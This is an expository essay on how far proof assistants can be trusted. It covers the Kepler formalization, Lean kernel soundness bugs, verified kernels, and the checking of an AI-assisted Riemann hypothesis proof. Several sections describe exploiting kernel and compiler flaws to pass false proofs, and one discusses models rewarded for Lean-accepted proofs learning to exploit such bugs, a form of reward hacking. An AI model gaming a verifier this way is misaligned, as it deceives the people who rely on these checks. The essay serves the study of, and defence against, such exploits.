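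Alexey Solovyev checked 43,078 linear programs in HOL Light in about 15 hours. Ordinary software did the hard part, finding out why each set of conditions had no solution. For example, the conditions x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6, x ≥ 5 and y ≥ 0 have no solution. Multiplying the first by 0.704 and adding it to the second gives 1.704x + 0.00032y ≤ 8.2176. Since y ≥ 0, x must be less than 4.83, which contradicts x ≥ 5. The software only had to supply multipliers such as 0.704. HOL Light did the addition itself, so a bug in the software could waste time but not get a false claim accepted.

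Checking the **inequalities** was by far the largest computation. The team divided them into more than 23,000 smaller ones and checked these on Microsoft's cloud computers, which took about 5,000 processor-hours. It took so long because HOL Light proved the result of every arithmetic operation as a theorem and never relied on the processor's rounding. Radboud University repeated the whole computation in October 2014 and got identical results.

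These computations were too large for one session of HOL Light, and the graph classification was in a different proof assistant. So the main formal theorem is conditional: if the inequalities hold and the list of tame graphs is complete, then Kepler's conjecture is true. A computer can check this theorem in about five hours, not counting the linear programs.

For the first condition, the team had to combine results from many separate sessions. HOL Light normally refuses to accept a theorem from another session without its proof. The team built a modified version that accepts such a theorem if all the definitions and axioms behind it are identical in both sessions, and used it only to assemble the inequalities. For the second, they translated the statement of the classification theorem by hand from Isabelle and assumed it in HOL Light.

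### A gap in the original argument

While preparing the blueprint, Hales and his collaborators found that one argument in the published proof was incomplete. It concerned the map that the neighboring balls make on a sphere around the central ball, where edges between nearby balls divide the surface into regions. Hales wanted to assume that every region's boundary was a simple polygon, but a few balls might form an island inside a region, connected to nothing else. His remedy was to slide the whole island around the central ball until one of its balls came close enough to a ball outside it to form a new edge. Sliding the island would not change the quantities he needed to bound.

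He had overlooked the possibility that the island might get stuck. One of its balls might bump into a ball on the far side of an existing edge. The island could then slide no further, but no new edge could form because it would cross the existing one. Hales and colleagues took about thirteen pages to prove that this never happens. They showed that if two balls touched across an edge, the edge would have to be more than 2.91 long. Edges of that length occur only around one special kind of region, and they checked case by case that such a region keeps the two balls apart. In one case, two edges with no endpoint in common would both have to pass between the balls. They calculated that these edges would have to come within 1.044 of each other, and ruled this out with a second calculation.

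Hales's claim was therefore correct, but his original proof was incomplete. Hales and colleagues call this gap the most significant error they found, and they also corrected hundreds of small ones. The referees' confidence in the result was justified, but they had missed the gap even though it was in the part of the proof that people could read. Hales's team found it when writing out the argument in full for a proof assistant, so some of the benefit of formalization came before any machine had checked the text.

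The formal proof lets the team vouch for the theorem, but it does not certify the 1998 proof. The team formalized the blueprint, which divides space differently and uses new inequalities, and they say they cannot vouch for the original text or code.

### What was left to trust

A proof assistant does most of a referee's work but leaves some for an auditor. Mark Adams, who worked on the project, says the auditor's job is to run the proof scripts, read the definitions and look for unapproved axioms. He thinks the auditor should assume the authors may be trying to cheat, since a team under pressure might exploit a flaw in the software to finish on time.

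To make the definitions easier to audit, the team kept the final statement short. It says that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a constant c such that a spherical container of radius r, if r is at least 1, contains at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

centers. A ball has volume 4π/3 and the container has volume 4πr³/3, so if there are N centers, the density is roughly N/r³. Dividing the bound by r³ gives π/√18 + c/r. The second term allows for balls near the wall and shrinks to nothing as the container grows, which leaves Kepler's 74 percent. The team also proved that the symbols in the statement behave as they should, for example that the number written "pi" is the sum of the series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …). A mathematician who knows nothing about the proof can check that this is the right theorem.

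The translation from Isabelle is harder to audit, and Hales calls it the weakest link in the project. If the HOL Light version of "tame" were slightly broader than the Isabelle version, some graphs might fit the definition without being on the list, and the main theorem would rest on a false assumption. There is no particular reason to suspect this. Both systems take the list from the same file, their logics are very similar, and the translation involved no new mathematics. But people did the translation by hand, and no kernel has checked it. Freek Wiedijk and John Harrison later made another translation, partly by machine, and Hales notes that someone still needs to compare it with his own.

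Hales would also change the definition of a planar graph, which came from a program he had designed around 1993 without formalization in mind. Proving the program correct was "a very unpleasant experience", because by then it had gone from Java through two other languages into HOL Light. He would also like to make the inequalities efficient enough to check on a laptop. At least three groups have rerun every part of the proof, including the team itself, Josef Urban and an anonymous referee, but many more people could do so if it took less computation.

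Formalizing the whole proof again in a single system would remove the need for the hand translation, and formalization has become much faster. According to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*, an AI system called Gauss helped complete a Lean proof of the best packing in eight dimensions in five days, building on a human team's detailed plan and partial formalization. The 24-dimensional case, with over 200,000 lines of code, took two weeks. Those proofs involve far less casework than Kepler's problem. In June 2026, a list of Lean challenge problems still marked the three-dimensional case, which Morrison submitted as *Kepler conjecture (optimal sphere packing in ℝ³)*, as "Not yet solved".

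## How far can the program that checks a proof be trusted?

A proof assistant is a large piece of software that searches for proofs, fills in routine steps and displays the results. Nobody could vouch for all of its code, so its designers let only one small part, the *kernel*, accept proofs. If the kernel works, mistakes elsewhere can waste time or make a good proof fail, but they can't get a false theorem accepted. It shouldn't matter who wrote the proof. In July 2026, however, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid proof that an AI had helped to write. Two months earlier, *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) had described a system in which AI proves that cryptographic software is correct, and had said that "AI output cannot compromise soundness" because Lean's kernel checks every proof.

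### Milner's design

In the 1970s, the computer scientist Robin Milner worked out how to protect a kernel. His first proof assistant, Stanford LCF, stored every step of a proof on a computer with about one megabyte of memory, and large proofs could fill it. Stanford LCF also had a fixed set of commands for breaking a goal into smaller ones, and users had to trust them. Gordon (2015), in *Tactics for mechanized reasoning*, explains how Milner solved both problems in the assistant's successor, Edinburgh LCF.

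Milner wanted users to be able to write their own commands, which he called *tactics*, without being able to damage the logic. So he made "theorem" a special type of data. Any program can build the formula 1 = 2, but the programming language lets only a few functions produce a theorem, each of them an axiom or a rule of inference. A typical rule takes the theorem "if A then B" and the theorem "A", and returns the theorem "B". The language rejects a formula given in place of either theorem. A tactic can be completely wrong, but it can produce a theorem only by using these functions, which yield only what follows from the axioms.

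The system could then discard each step after performing it, to save memory. HOL Light and Isabelle, which checked the Kepler proof, both use Milner's design. Its drawback is that the user gets a theorem but no record that a different program could check, so a skeptic has to trust the kernel.

### The de Bruijn criterion

The alternative is to store the whole proof in its lowest-level form. Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk named the *de Bruijn criterion* for this approach after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. A proof assistant meets it if a small independent program can check its proofs. The stored proof may be huge, but the checker can be small because it only has to confirm that each step follows one of a few rules. Paulson (2022) points out in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that people who distrust both the proof and the proof assistant can write a checker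 themselves. They then have to trust only their own program and the logic.

Rocq and Lean store proofs in this way. Lean's official kernel is written in C++, and its main independent checker is *nanoda*, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

### The rest of the trusted base

Even a perfect kernel depends on other things. For an accepted Lean proof to be valid, all of these have to be in order:

- the logic, which must not allow anyone to derive a contradiction;
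- the kernel, which must apply the rules of that logic correctly;
- the compiler, which turns the kernel's source code into machine instructions, and the runtime, which manages memory while they run;
- the operating system and the hardware.

People found flaws in the third layer several times in 2026. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how running a verified compression program on many test inputs exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime. Lean's release notes (2026) describe a counter in the runtime that could overflow. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use the overflow to corrupt the kernel's data and make it accept a proof of a false statement.

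The compiler caused another failure. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Anthropic's formal proof of it takes 13 million lines, but Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, got Lean to accept a bogus proof short enough for a screenshot. Lean lets users settle a calculation by compiling and running it, which is faster than having the kernel work through it. Ilunga, who works at the security firm Trail of Bits, found a function for extracting part of a text that behaved differently in the two cases. For a part starting far beyond the end of the text, the function's logical definition gave an empty result, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text was equal to a nonempty one, and anything follows from a contradiction. The kernel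 was not at fault. Using this shortcut adds an axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler, and Lean will list that axiom for a reader who asks what the proof depends on.

Even if all these layers work, the specification may still be wrong. In a mailing-list discussion with Schmalz and others, Paulson wrote that he had never seen a piece of work spoiled by a soundness bug in a theorem prover, but had seen many spoiled by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. For this reason he wants people to write formal proofs that others can read. If a definition is wrong, the argument is likely to proceed in an unexpected way, and a reader may notice.

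### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if we repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, we get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong by two specialists who give their names as Max and Thomas, reports that Kumar knew the proof was bogus. They write that he had found a flaw in the kernel and used it to draw attention to his company, which relies on a rival checker called Candle.

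Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains how the proof got through in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean's users define new types of data by listing the ways to build them. For example, a tree might be a node with a list of smaller trees attached. This definition is *nested*, because the type it defines, "tree", appears inside another type, "list of trees". To check a nested definition, the kernel first rewrote it in a simpler form. The rewriting left out the parts that make no difference to the data being defined, so the kernel never checked them. Kumar's proof had an invalid expression in one of these parts.

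Nanoda did check that place, but it had an unrelated flaw. When an expression picked one component out of a structure, nanoda did not verify the name of the structure's type. The invalid expression was of this kind, so nanoda wrongly approved it.

On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short derivation of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda flaw, and it had been repaired a week earlier, so only an out-of-date copy accepted the proof. Kumar thinks this timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested that AI models had recently become good enough to find such flaws. Lean's notes for July 22 provide some support for this, since they credit Patrick Hulin and the model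 GPT-5.6 Sol with finding a different flaw in the kernel.

Ordinary Lean code would not have exposed the Collatz flaw, because the part of Lean that reads the user's text would have rejected the definition. Kumar's proof bypassed that part with *metaprogramming*, code that builds definitions and sends them straight to the kernel. Some people proposed restricting metaprogramming, but de Moura calls this misguided because an attacker could also tamper with Lean's compiled files or its memory. The kernel has to reject a bad definition wherever it comes from, or users must again trust the rest of the system.

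The flaw was serious because it could be exploited even with *comparator*, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs whose authors may be cheating. Comparator runs the author's code in isolation, exports the finished proof, and has the kernel check it against a trusted statement of the theorem. When they announced the fix, Lean's developers urged anyone dealing with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

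*Lean4Lean* (2024) had already warned about this part of the kernel. It pointed out that Mario Carneiro's 2019 proof that Lean's logic is sound no longer applied directly to Lean 4, partly because of Lean 4's nested definitions. The paper also describes a project to write a kernel in Lean and prove it correct. That kernel, lean4lean, had copied the official treatment of nested definitions, including the flaw, and the correctness proof did not yet cover them. De Moura thinks that finishing this part of the proof would have exposed the flaw.

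Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI model specialized in cybersecurity, which led to six more fixes. Lean's August release notes list three of them as repairs of soundness bugs and a fourth as a possible one. One of the bugs could have let a false proof past comparator. Nanoda caught all of them.

### Is a second checker worth having?

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, has long thought stored proofs unnecessary. Two days after the fix, he complained in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson 2026) that storing proofs for a second program to check uses a great deal of memory, yet he knew of no case in which a second program had caught a soundness error that got past a kernel. Nanoda, one such program, had just missed an error of this kind. He compares the practice to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, only for the towing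 to make the first car break down and the spare to fail too.

Paulson thinks the systems that store proofs also put too much into the kernel. In Isabelle and HOL Light, developers construct recursive definitions and data types from a few basic principles. This is tedious, but the kernel checks the construction, so a mistake in it cannot produce a contradiction. Lean and Rocq build many of these features into the kernel itself. Nested definitions caused the Collatz flaw in Lean, and recursive functions caused several in Rocq. Paulson says his own system, Isabelle, has had few soundness bugs, but he doesn't claim it has none.

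De Moura disagreed, replying that checking a proof with an independent kernel still works if users keep both programs up to date, because fooling both had taken two distinct bugs. Selsam's search supports him, since a second checker would have stopped every false proof allowed by the bugs it found. Nobody had tried to use those bugs to pass off a false theorem, so Paulson could still say that he knew of no real case.

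Another flaw, found later in Lean's official kernel, counts against de Moura. According to Lean's release notes, the kernel sometimes failed to reject an expression whose type it could not work out. This time a single mistake was enough to get a bogus proof past both the kernel and Nanoda, even though Nanoda had been written separately and in a different language. Paulson's complaint about the size of the kernel also stands, and Lean's developers seem to take it seriously, since Arthur Adjedj is now working on simpler kernels.

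### Kernels with proofs of their own

In October 2026 Lean's developers released a kernel with a proof of its correctness. De Moura says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that the AI system Claude wrote both the kernel, *con-leche*, and the proof, under heavy supervision by Breitner. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a *model* in set theory, which means that the accepted definitions can be interpreted as sets in a way that makes every accepted theorem true. A contradiction is not true under any interpretation, so con-leche can never accept one. This rules out programming mistakes like the one Kumar used. Con-leche checks Lean's main mathematical library of 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds.

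The proof is about con-leche's source code, and the compiler or runtime might still turn correct source code into a faulty program. So Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and then used a verification tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, *con-ron*, follows the same checking algorithm. Rust has its own compiler and runtime, which are very unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's. Lean users can now check a proof with the official kernel and all four of the others in a single command:

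| Kernel | Written in | Reason to trust it | What it has in common with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | C++ | long use, repairs | Lean's runtime |
| nanoda | Rust | written independently | at least one past flaw |
| lean4lean | Lean | correctness proof under way | closely follows the official kernel |
| con-leche | Lean | proof of consistency | Lean's compiler and runtime |
| con-ron | Rust | proof that it matches con-leche | con-leche's algorithm |

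### Who checks the checker?

Our reason to trust con-leche is a proof that it is consistent, but that proof was checked by the official kernel, whose flaws were the reason for writing con-leche. If the kernel was wrong to accept the proof, con-leche might be unsound. Having con-leche check the proof would not help much, since a program that accepted everything would accept that proof too. The proof also came from an AI, the kind of author that people now want kernels to guard against.

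The proof is still good evidence. Exploiting the flaws found in the official kernel took strange constructions, which an honest attempt to prove con-leche consistent would be very unlikely to produce by accident. People can also check the proof for such constructions or run it through nanoda. But these are ordinary reasons for confidence, like those for the four color theorem in 1977, and not further formal proofs.

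The second assumption in con-leche's proof is that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Proving in Lean that con-leche never accepts a contradiction would amount to proving Lean's consistency in Lean, so the proof has to assume something more. According to *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro's earlier proof needed the standard axioms together with *inaccessible cardinals*, which are infinite sets so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. Most mathematicians would be astonished if this theory turned out to be inconsistent, but they believe in it because people have long worked with it without finding a contradiction.

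Adding checkers does not end the regress, but it makes a false theorem less likely to get through, because every checker would have to wrongly accept the same proof. Suppose a proof written in good faith has a one in a million chance of triggering a flaw in one kernel, and the same chance with another. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance of triggering both is one in a trillion. Shared flaws make the real chance higher, so it helps that the five kernels differ in language, design and authorship.

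### When the author is looking for flaws

This calculation assumes that the author isn't trying to trigger the flaws. Someone who is trying needs to find one flaw in each kernel and combine them in a single proof, as Kumar did. A second checker might make that search twice as long, or somewhat more, but it does not make success a million times less likely.

Like casting out nines, a kernel performs the same test every time, with no equivalent of the secret prime in the multiplication example. Its source code is public, and an attacker can try bad proofs on it in private as often as necessary.

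Until recently, few people had both the skill and the motive to do this. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max argues that AI companies are about to create many such attackers by accident. They train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts. A model that exploits a flaw in the kernel gets the same reward as one that finds a real proof, so training reinforces both behaviors. He adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI was looking for all the kernel bugs it found, or whether some turned up when a model cheated in training.

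He has bet Thomas $256 that within a year someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, attracts the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and takes at least 48 hours to expose as flawed. Thomas, who writes and reviews metaprograms for a living, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but he thinks people will catch the cheats quickly. Comparator's exported file contains only definitions and proofs and cannot run any code, so experts can safely examine it in many ways. If the kernels accept a flawed proof, some other tool is likely to flag it. For example, Lean immediately rejects the bad definition from the Collatz proof if someone writes it out as ordinary Lean text.

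Thomas worries more about long proofs, since a model can easily produce 100 million lines and a flaw might be anywhere in them. Long proofs are also the hardest to check twice. De Moura warned in October that the current way of running external kernels would not scale to the largest projects, one of which was already over 50 million lines long. People did run the proof of the Riemann hypothesis through some of these kernels, but at 17 million lines it was about a third as long.

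## What did people check before certifying a proof of the Riemann hypothesis too long to read?

All five kernels start from the same formal statement. They can confirm that a proof proves it, but only a reader can tell whether it means what people had in mind. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a small example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

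∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It should have required a, b and c to be positive.

This mistake would probably come to light, because nobody could prove the statement. A faulty statement that happens to be true is more dangerous. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) describes an early attempt to formalize the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about pairs of prime numbers, in Isabelle. The definition of "prime" was wrong, and no number satisfied it. Any claim about all primes was then true, since there were no primes to violate it. Isabelle correctly accepted the proof, but the proof established nothing about the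 real primes.

The usual precaution is to test definitions on cases where people know the answer. Anyone who had tried to prove that 7 is prime under the faulty definition would have failed and looked for the reason. DeDeo and Duede compare such tests to software tests. Passing them adds evidence that a definition is right but never proves it, and a leader of the sphere packing formalization told DeDeo and Duede that some errors stay hidden until someone tries something very bizarre or very deep.

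### Four questions

Buzzard wrote his post for people who hear that a theorem must be correct because Lean has checked it, especially when an AI wrote the code. He thinks they should first ask four questions. The Lean and Mathlib communities used them nine days later, in roughly this form:

1. Is the formal statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not some other?
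4. Is the proof valid?

The first calls for judgment, and computers can do most of the work on the other three, though there can be a lot of it. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary use of a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also put the code in a *sandbox*, which isolates it from the rest of the machine, because AI-written code could in theory delete all his files.

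The third question is needed because an author's code can change what a statement means. A file might redefine a familiar term or add an axiom, then prove a theorem with the expected name. Comparator guards against this. The person checking supplies the trusted statement in a *challenge* file with the proof left blank, and the author's *solution* file must supply the proof. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, the solution may use only axioms from a permitted list.

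The questions can help honest authors too. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website's operators asked them about the 26 Lean files behind their own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved. The kernels could not detect those overstatements because they do not check the web pages.

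### Code that proves something else

The same problem occurred on a larger scale in OpenAI's release of October 2026. About 45 percent of its 722 papers came with some Lean code. In the Xena Project post, Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code and reports that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a commutative algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive, rather than the conjecture itself.

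OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the formalizations were complete. Someone who knew only that the paper "comes with Lean code" might mistakenly think that a kernel had checked Lech's conjecture. When Buzzard wrote, nobody had yet asked all four questions about many of the other results, though he had no reason to think those results would fail.

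Confirming that the code states the right theorem can take a great deal of reading. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The classification theorem lists them as a few infinite families and 26 *sporadic* groups that fit into none of the families. A formal version has to define every group on the list. In October, the company Axiom announced a formal proof whose theorem statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. The Hodge conjecture, which is still unproved, takes over 10,000 lines just to state, because Lean's main library, Mathlib, does not yet define some of the concepts.

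Buzzard thinks the best evidence for Axiom's statement is that Axiom's code proves it. This is less circular than it sounds. If the definition of a sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and no valid proof could exist. But the argument is much weaker against a definition that is too broad, because a list with too many groups is easier to prove complete, so a proof would not expose the mistake.

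### A checked theorem with an unchecked text

Code published with a paper can also state the right theorem but prove it differently from the paper. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), OpenAI announced a proof on September 8, 2026 that about ten thousand AI agents had produced in 88 hours. The proof shows that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. OpenAI published a paper along with the Lean code, and described the code as a formalization of the paper's results.

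Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the Lean proof gives no assurance that the paper's argument is correct. They begin with a much simpler case. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The claim is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a bad proof, according to which

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²,

and both factors are nonnegative. This is wrong twice over. At x = 0 the product is −1 but p(0) is 1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1. They then asked ChatGPT to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It returned a proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true and the formal proof is valid, but the text is still wrong.

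Bastounis and colleagues found two places where OpenAI's Lean code departs from its paper. One is a lemma about solving a certain equation on a torus. It bounds the first m derivatives of the solution in terms of derivatives of the input function F. The bound in the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest result in the Lean code uses m + 5.

The difference comes from how the two proofs add up an infinite series. Both break F into waves, one for each point k of a two-dimensional grid. Taking m derivatives of the solution can multiply a wave by about |k|ᵐ, where |k| is the distance of k from the origin, and solving the equation can multiply it by another |k|. If we have a bound on m + 4 derivatives of F, the waves in F shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴, so the terms of the series shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|³. The number of grid points at a distance of about r is proportional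 to r, so together they contribute at most about 1/r², and the series has a finite sum. The Lean proof assumes a bound on one more derivative of F, which gives 1/|k|⁴. That series converges more easily, but the resulting lemma is weaker than the paper's.

The other mismatch is in a bound involving the fluid's pressure. The Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument, and does not use a theorem that the paper takes from the literature.

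Neither mismatch shows that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that it is. They also accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. They point out that an AI writing such code uses the text as a guide and revises its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it. Nothing in this procedure rewards the AI for following the text. If the text has a gap, the AI has an incentive to work around it, and readers of the text may never learn that it existed.

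Bastounis and colleagues also argue that a program able to resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose would have to solve problems harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. This worst-case result doesn't prevent people from comparing a particular paper with its code, although the researchers found that work delicate and very slow.

In DeDeo and Duede's terms, a formal proof *represents* a theorem if its statement means the same thing as the theorem, and it *tracks* an informal proof if it follows the same reasoning. Vouching for the theorem requires only representation, but vouching for the paper also requires tracking. Hales's team made this distinction when it vouched for Kepler's conjecture but not for the 1998 proof. The distinction matters in practice because a mathematician who wants to use the lemma with m + 4 derivatives gets no support from the Lean code, even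 though the code proves the main theorem.

### What human reviewers read

So someone still has to read the papers. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI had announced ten other results, each with a chapter in a manuscript and a formal proof in Lean. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, went through 18 reviewer reports on the chapters. In the main results, they found no confirmed substantive error that survived further examination.

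The reviewers had not all read to the same depth, so a report of no errors has to be weighed by how much the reviewer checked. One recalculated a constant in the first chapter, getting about 0.6044, and judged the argument consistent, but would not claim to have rederived every estimate. Three chapters had only one report each.

Reviewers withdrew an objection to the sixth chapter after tracing it to a missing symbol in their copy of the text. They had reported that a condition that should have concerned the probability of failure concerned the probability of success, and they had a counterexample to the formula. In OpenAI's typeset manuscript, a bar over one symbol made the formula refer to failure, as it should. Software had dropped the bar when it extracted the text from the PDF.

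No one has yet established that the eighth chapter proves its main result, an inequality from Ehrhart's volume conjecture. One reviewer asked for minor revisions. The other had no counterexample but asked for major revisions because several steps in the analysis were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as incompletely verified. OpenAI's Lean code includes a proof of the main result, so if the formal statement is right, the inequality is true even if the chapter's proof is flawed.

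They also warn against confusing the theorem in Lean or in the manuscript with the advertised achievement. The fourth chapter refutes Connes's rigidity conjecture by constructing an infinite family of groups. Another mathematician, Zhou, independently refuted it with a single pair of groups. Zhou's work makes it much safer to say that the conjecture is false, but it does not confirm that OpenAI's infinite family exists.

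### Seventeen million lines

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge posted his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a four-page note and an archive of Lean code. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the code contained no comments. Alpöge admitted in the note that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He and Claude had drafted a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he decided not to publish it. Since there was no paper to compare with the code, people could go straight to Buzzard's four questions.

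The first was unusually easy. Alpöge had used the statement of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib. In ordinary notation it reads:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is about all its other zeros. Lean's natural numbers start at 0 here too, but this time that is correct, because n = 0 gives −2. If they started at 1, the statement would not exclude −2 and would be false. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input, so the statement also excludes 1.

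This is one line, but it depends on Mathlib's definition of ζ. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted the statement carefully. There was also a check of a different kind. Mathematicians have long known that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, which says that for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than

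e^γ · n · ln ln n,

where e^γ is about 1.781. The divisors of 5,040 itself add up to 19,344, just over the bound of about 19,237. Maier reports that people combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization to get a proof of Robin's inequality, which passed a full comparator run. Anyone who doubts Mathlib's definition of ζ can look at that theorem instead, since stating it takes only divisors, logarithms and one constant.

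Andrew Sutherland of MIT used Claude Code to run much of the checking for the other three questions, and posted the results as they came in. The archive's five main theorems are the Riemann hypothesis and four about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ that describe how primes are distributed in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The table shows the status at 22:05 UTC on November 20, from Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The "export" is the whole proof in a single file of about 62 gigabytes.

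| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| All 175,187 files compile | yes, at 16:43 |
| Copy of Mathlib is the official one | yes, byte for byte |
| Axioms behind the five theorems | only Lean's three standard ones |
| Official kernel on the compiled files | accepted all, at about 18:17 |
| lean4lean on the compiled files | accepted all |
| nanoda on the export | accepted, in 28 minutes |
| con-leche on the export | accepted, in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
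| con-leche's comparison of statements | all five match Mathlib-only versions |
| Official kernel on the export | still running |
| Comparator | statements and axioms passed, kernels still running |

The second row matters because the same one-line statement could mean something else in an altered copy of Mathlib.

Some programs could not complete their checks at first. Lean4lean stopped on five files when it reached its step limit, and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not check the proof at all, because it used a kind of data type they did not support. A newer version of con-leche did support it. In each case, the program had reported that it could not finish, not that it had found a mistake.

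Meanwhile, dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same export. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, compiled all the files on the university's servers, replayed them through the official kernel and ran nanoda. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that everything had passed by November 21. He also searched the source files for anything that might introduce an unproved assumption.

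It was worth running so many kernels because, as Maier notes, some of the code bypassed the checks that Lean normally makes before a proof reaches the kernel. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture had also bypassed them. There was no sign that Claude had tried to exploit a bug in Lean, and Breitner (2026), con-leche's author, says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to do so unless someone asked it to.

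### What the communities certified

The Lean and Mathlib communities published their joint statement at 13:55 UTC on November 21. They went through Buzzard's four questions and certified that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". For the third question they cited two independent tools, comparator and con-leche's comparison mode. For the fourth they listed the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers that others had written in various programming languages.

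The statement may have been premature in listing the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. Sutherland's run had not finished the evening before, and Maier reports that it still had no result on the morning of November 22, though someone else may have completed one. The gap mattered little, since the official kernel had already accepted all the compiled files and several other kernels had accepted the export. Experts differed over how much checking to wait for. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything being fishy was "approximately zero", while Buzzard was waiting for comparator to finish.

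On November 25 Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten version of the proof. It has about 76,000 lines, not many more than Gonthier's proof of the four color theorem, and its five statements are identical to Alpöge's. Rubinstein ran it through comparator with six kernels, including a version of the official kernel that, as de Moura explains, stops if something corrupts its memory. All six accepted it within five hours. Someone who only wants to vouch for the theorem no longer needs the original 17 million lines, which this check does not certify.

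The communities certified less than the headlines suggested. Their statement mentions only the Riemann hypothesis, although Sutherland's and Rubinstein's checks also covered four theorems about Dirichlet L-functions. Those four theorems are narrower than the name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" might suggest. As the website *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* points out, they do not cover Dedekind zeta functions or automorphic L-functions, to which mathematicians also extend the hypothesis.

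The communities also did not certify any explanation of why the proof works. They ended by looking forward to the work that would "help explain the new ideas in this proof". According to Maier, nobody at that point, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, deny that something so unintelligible is a proof.

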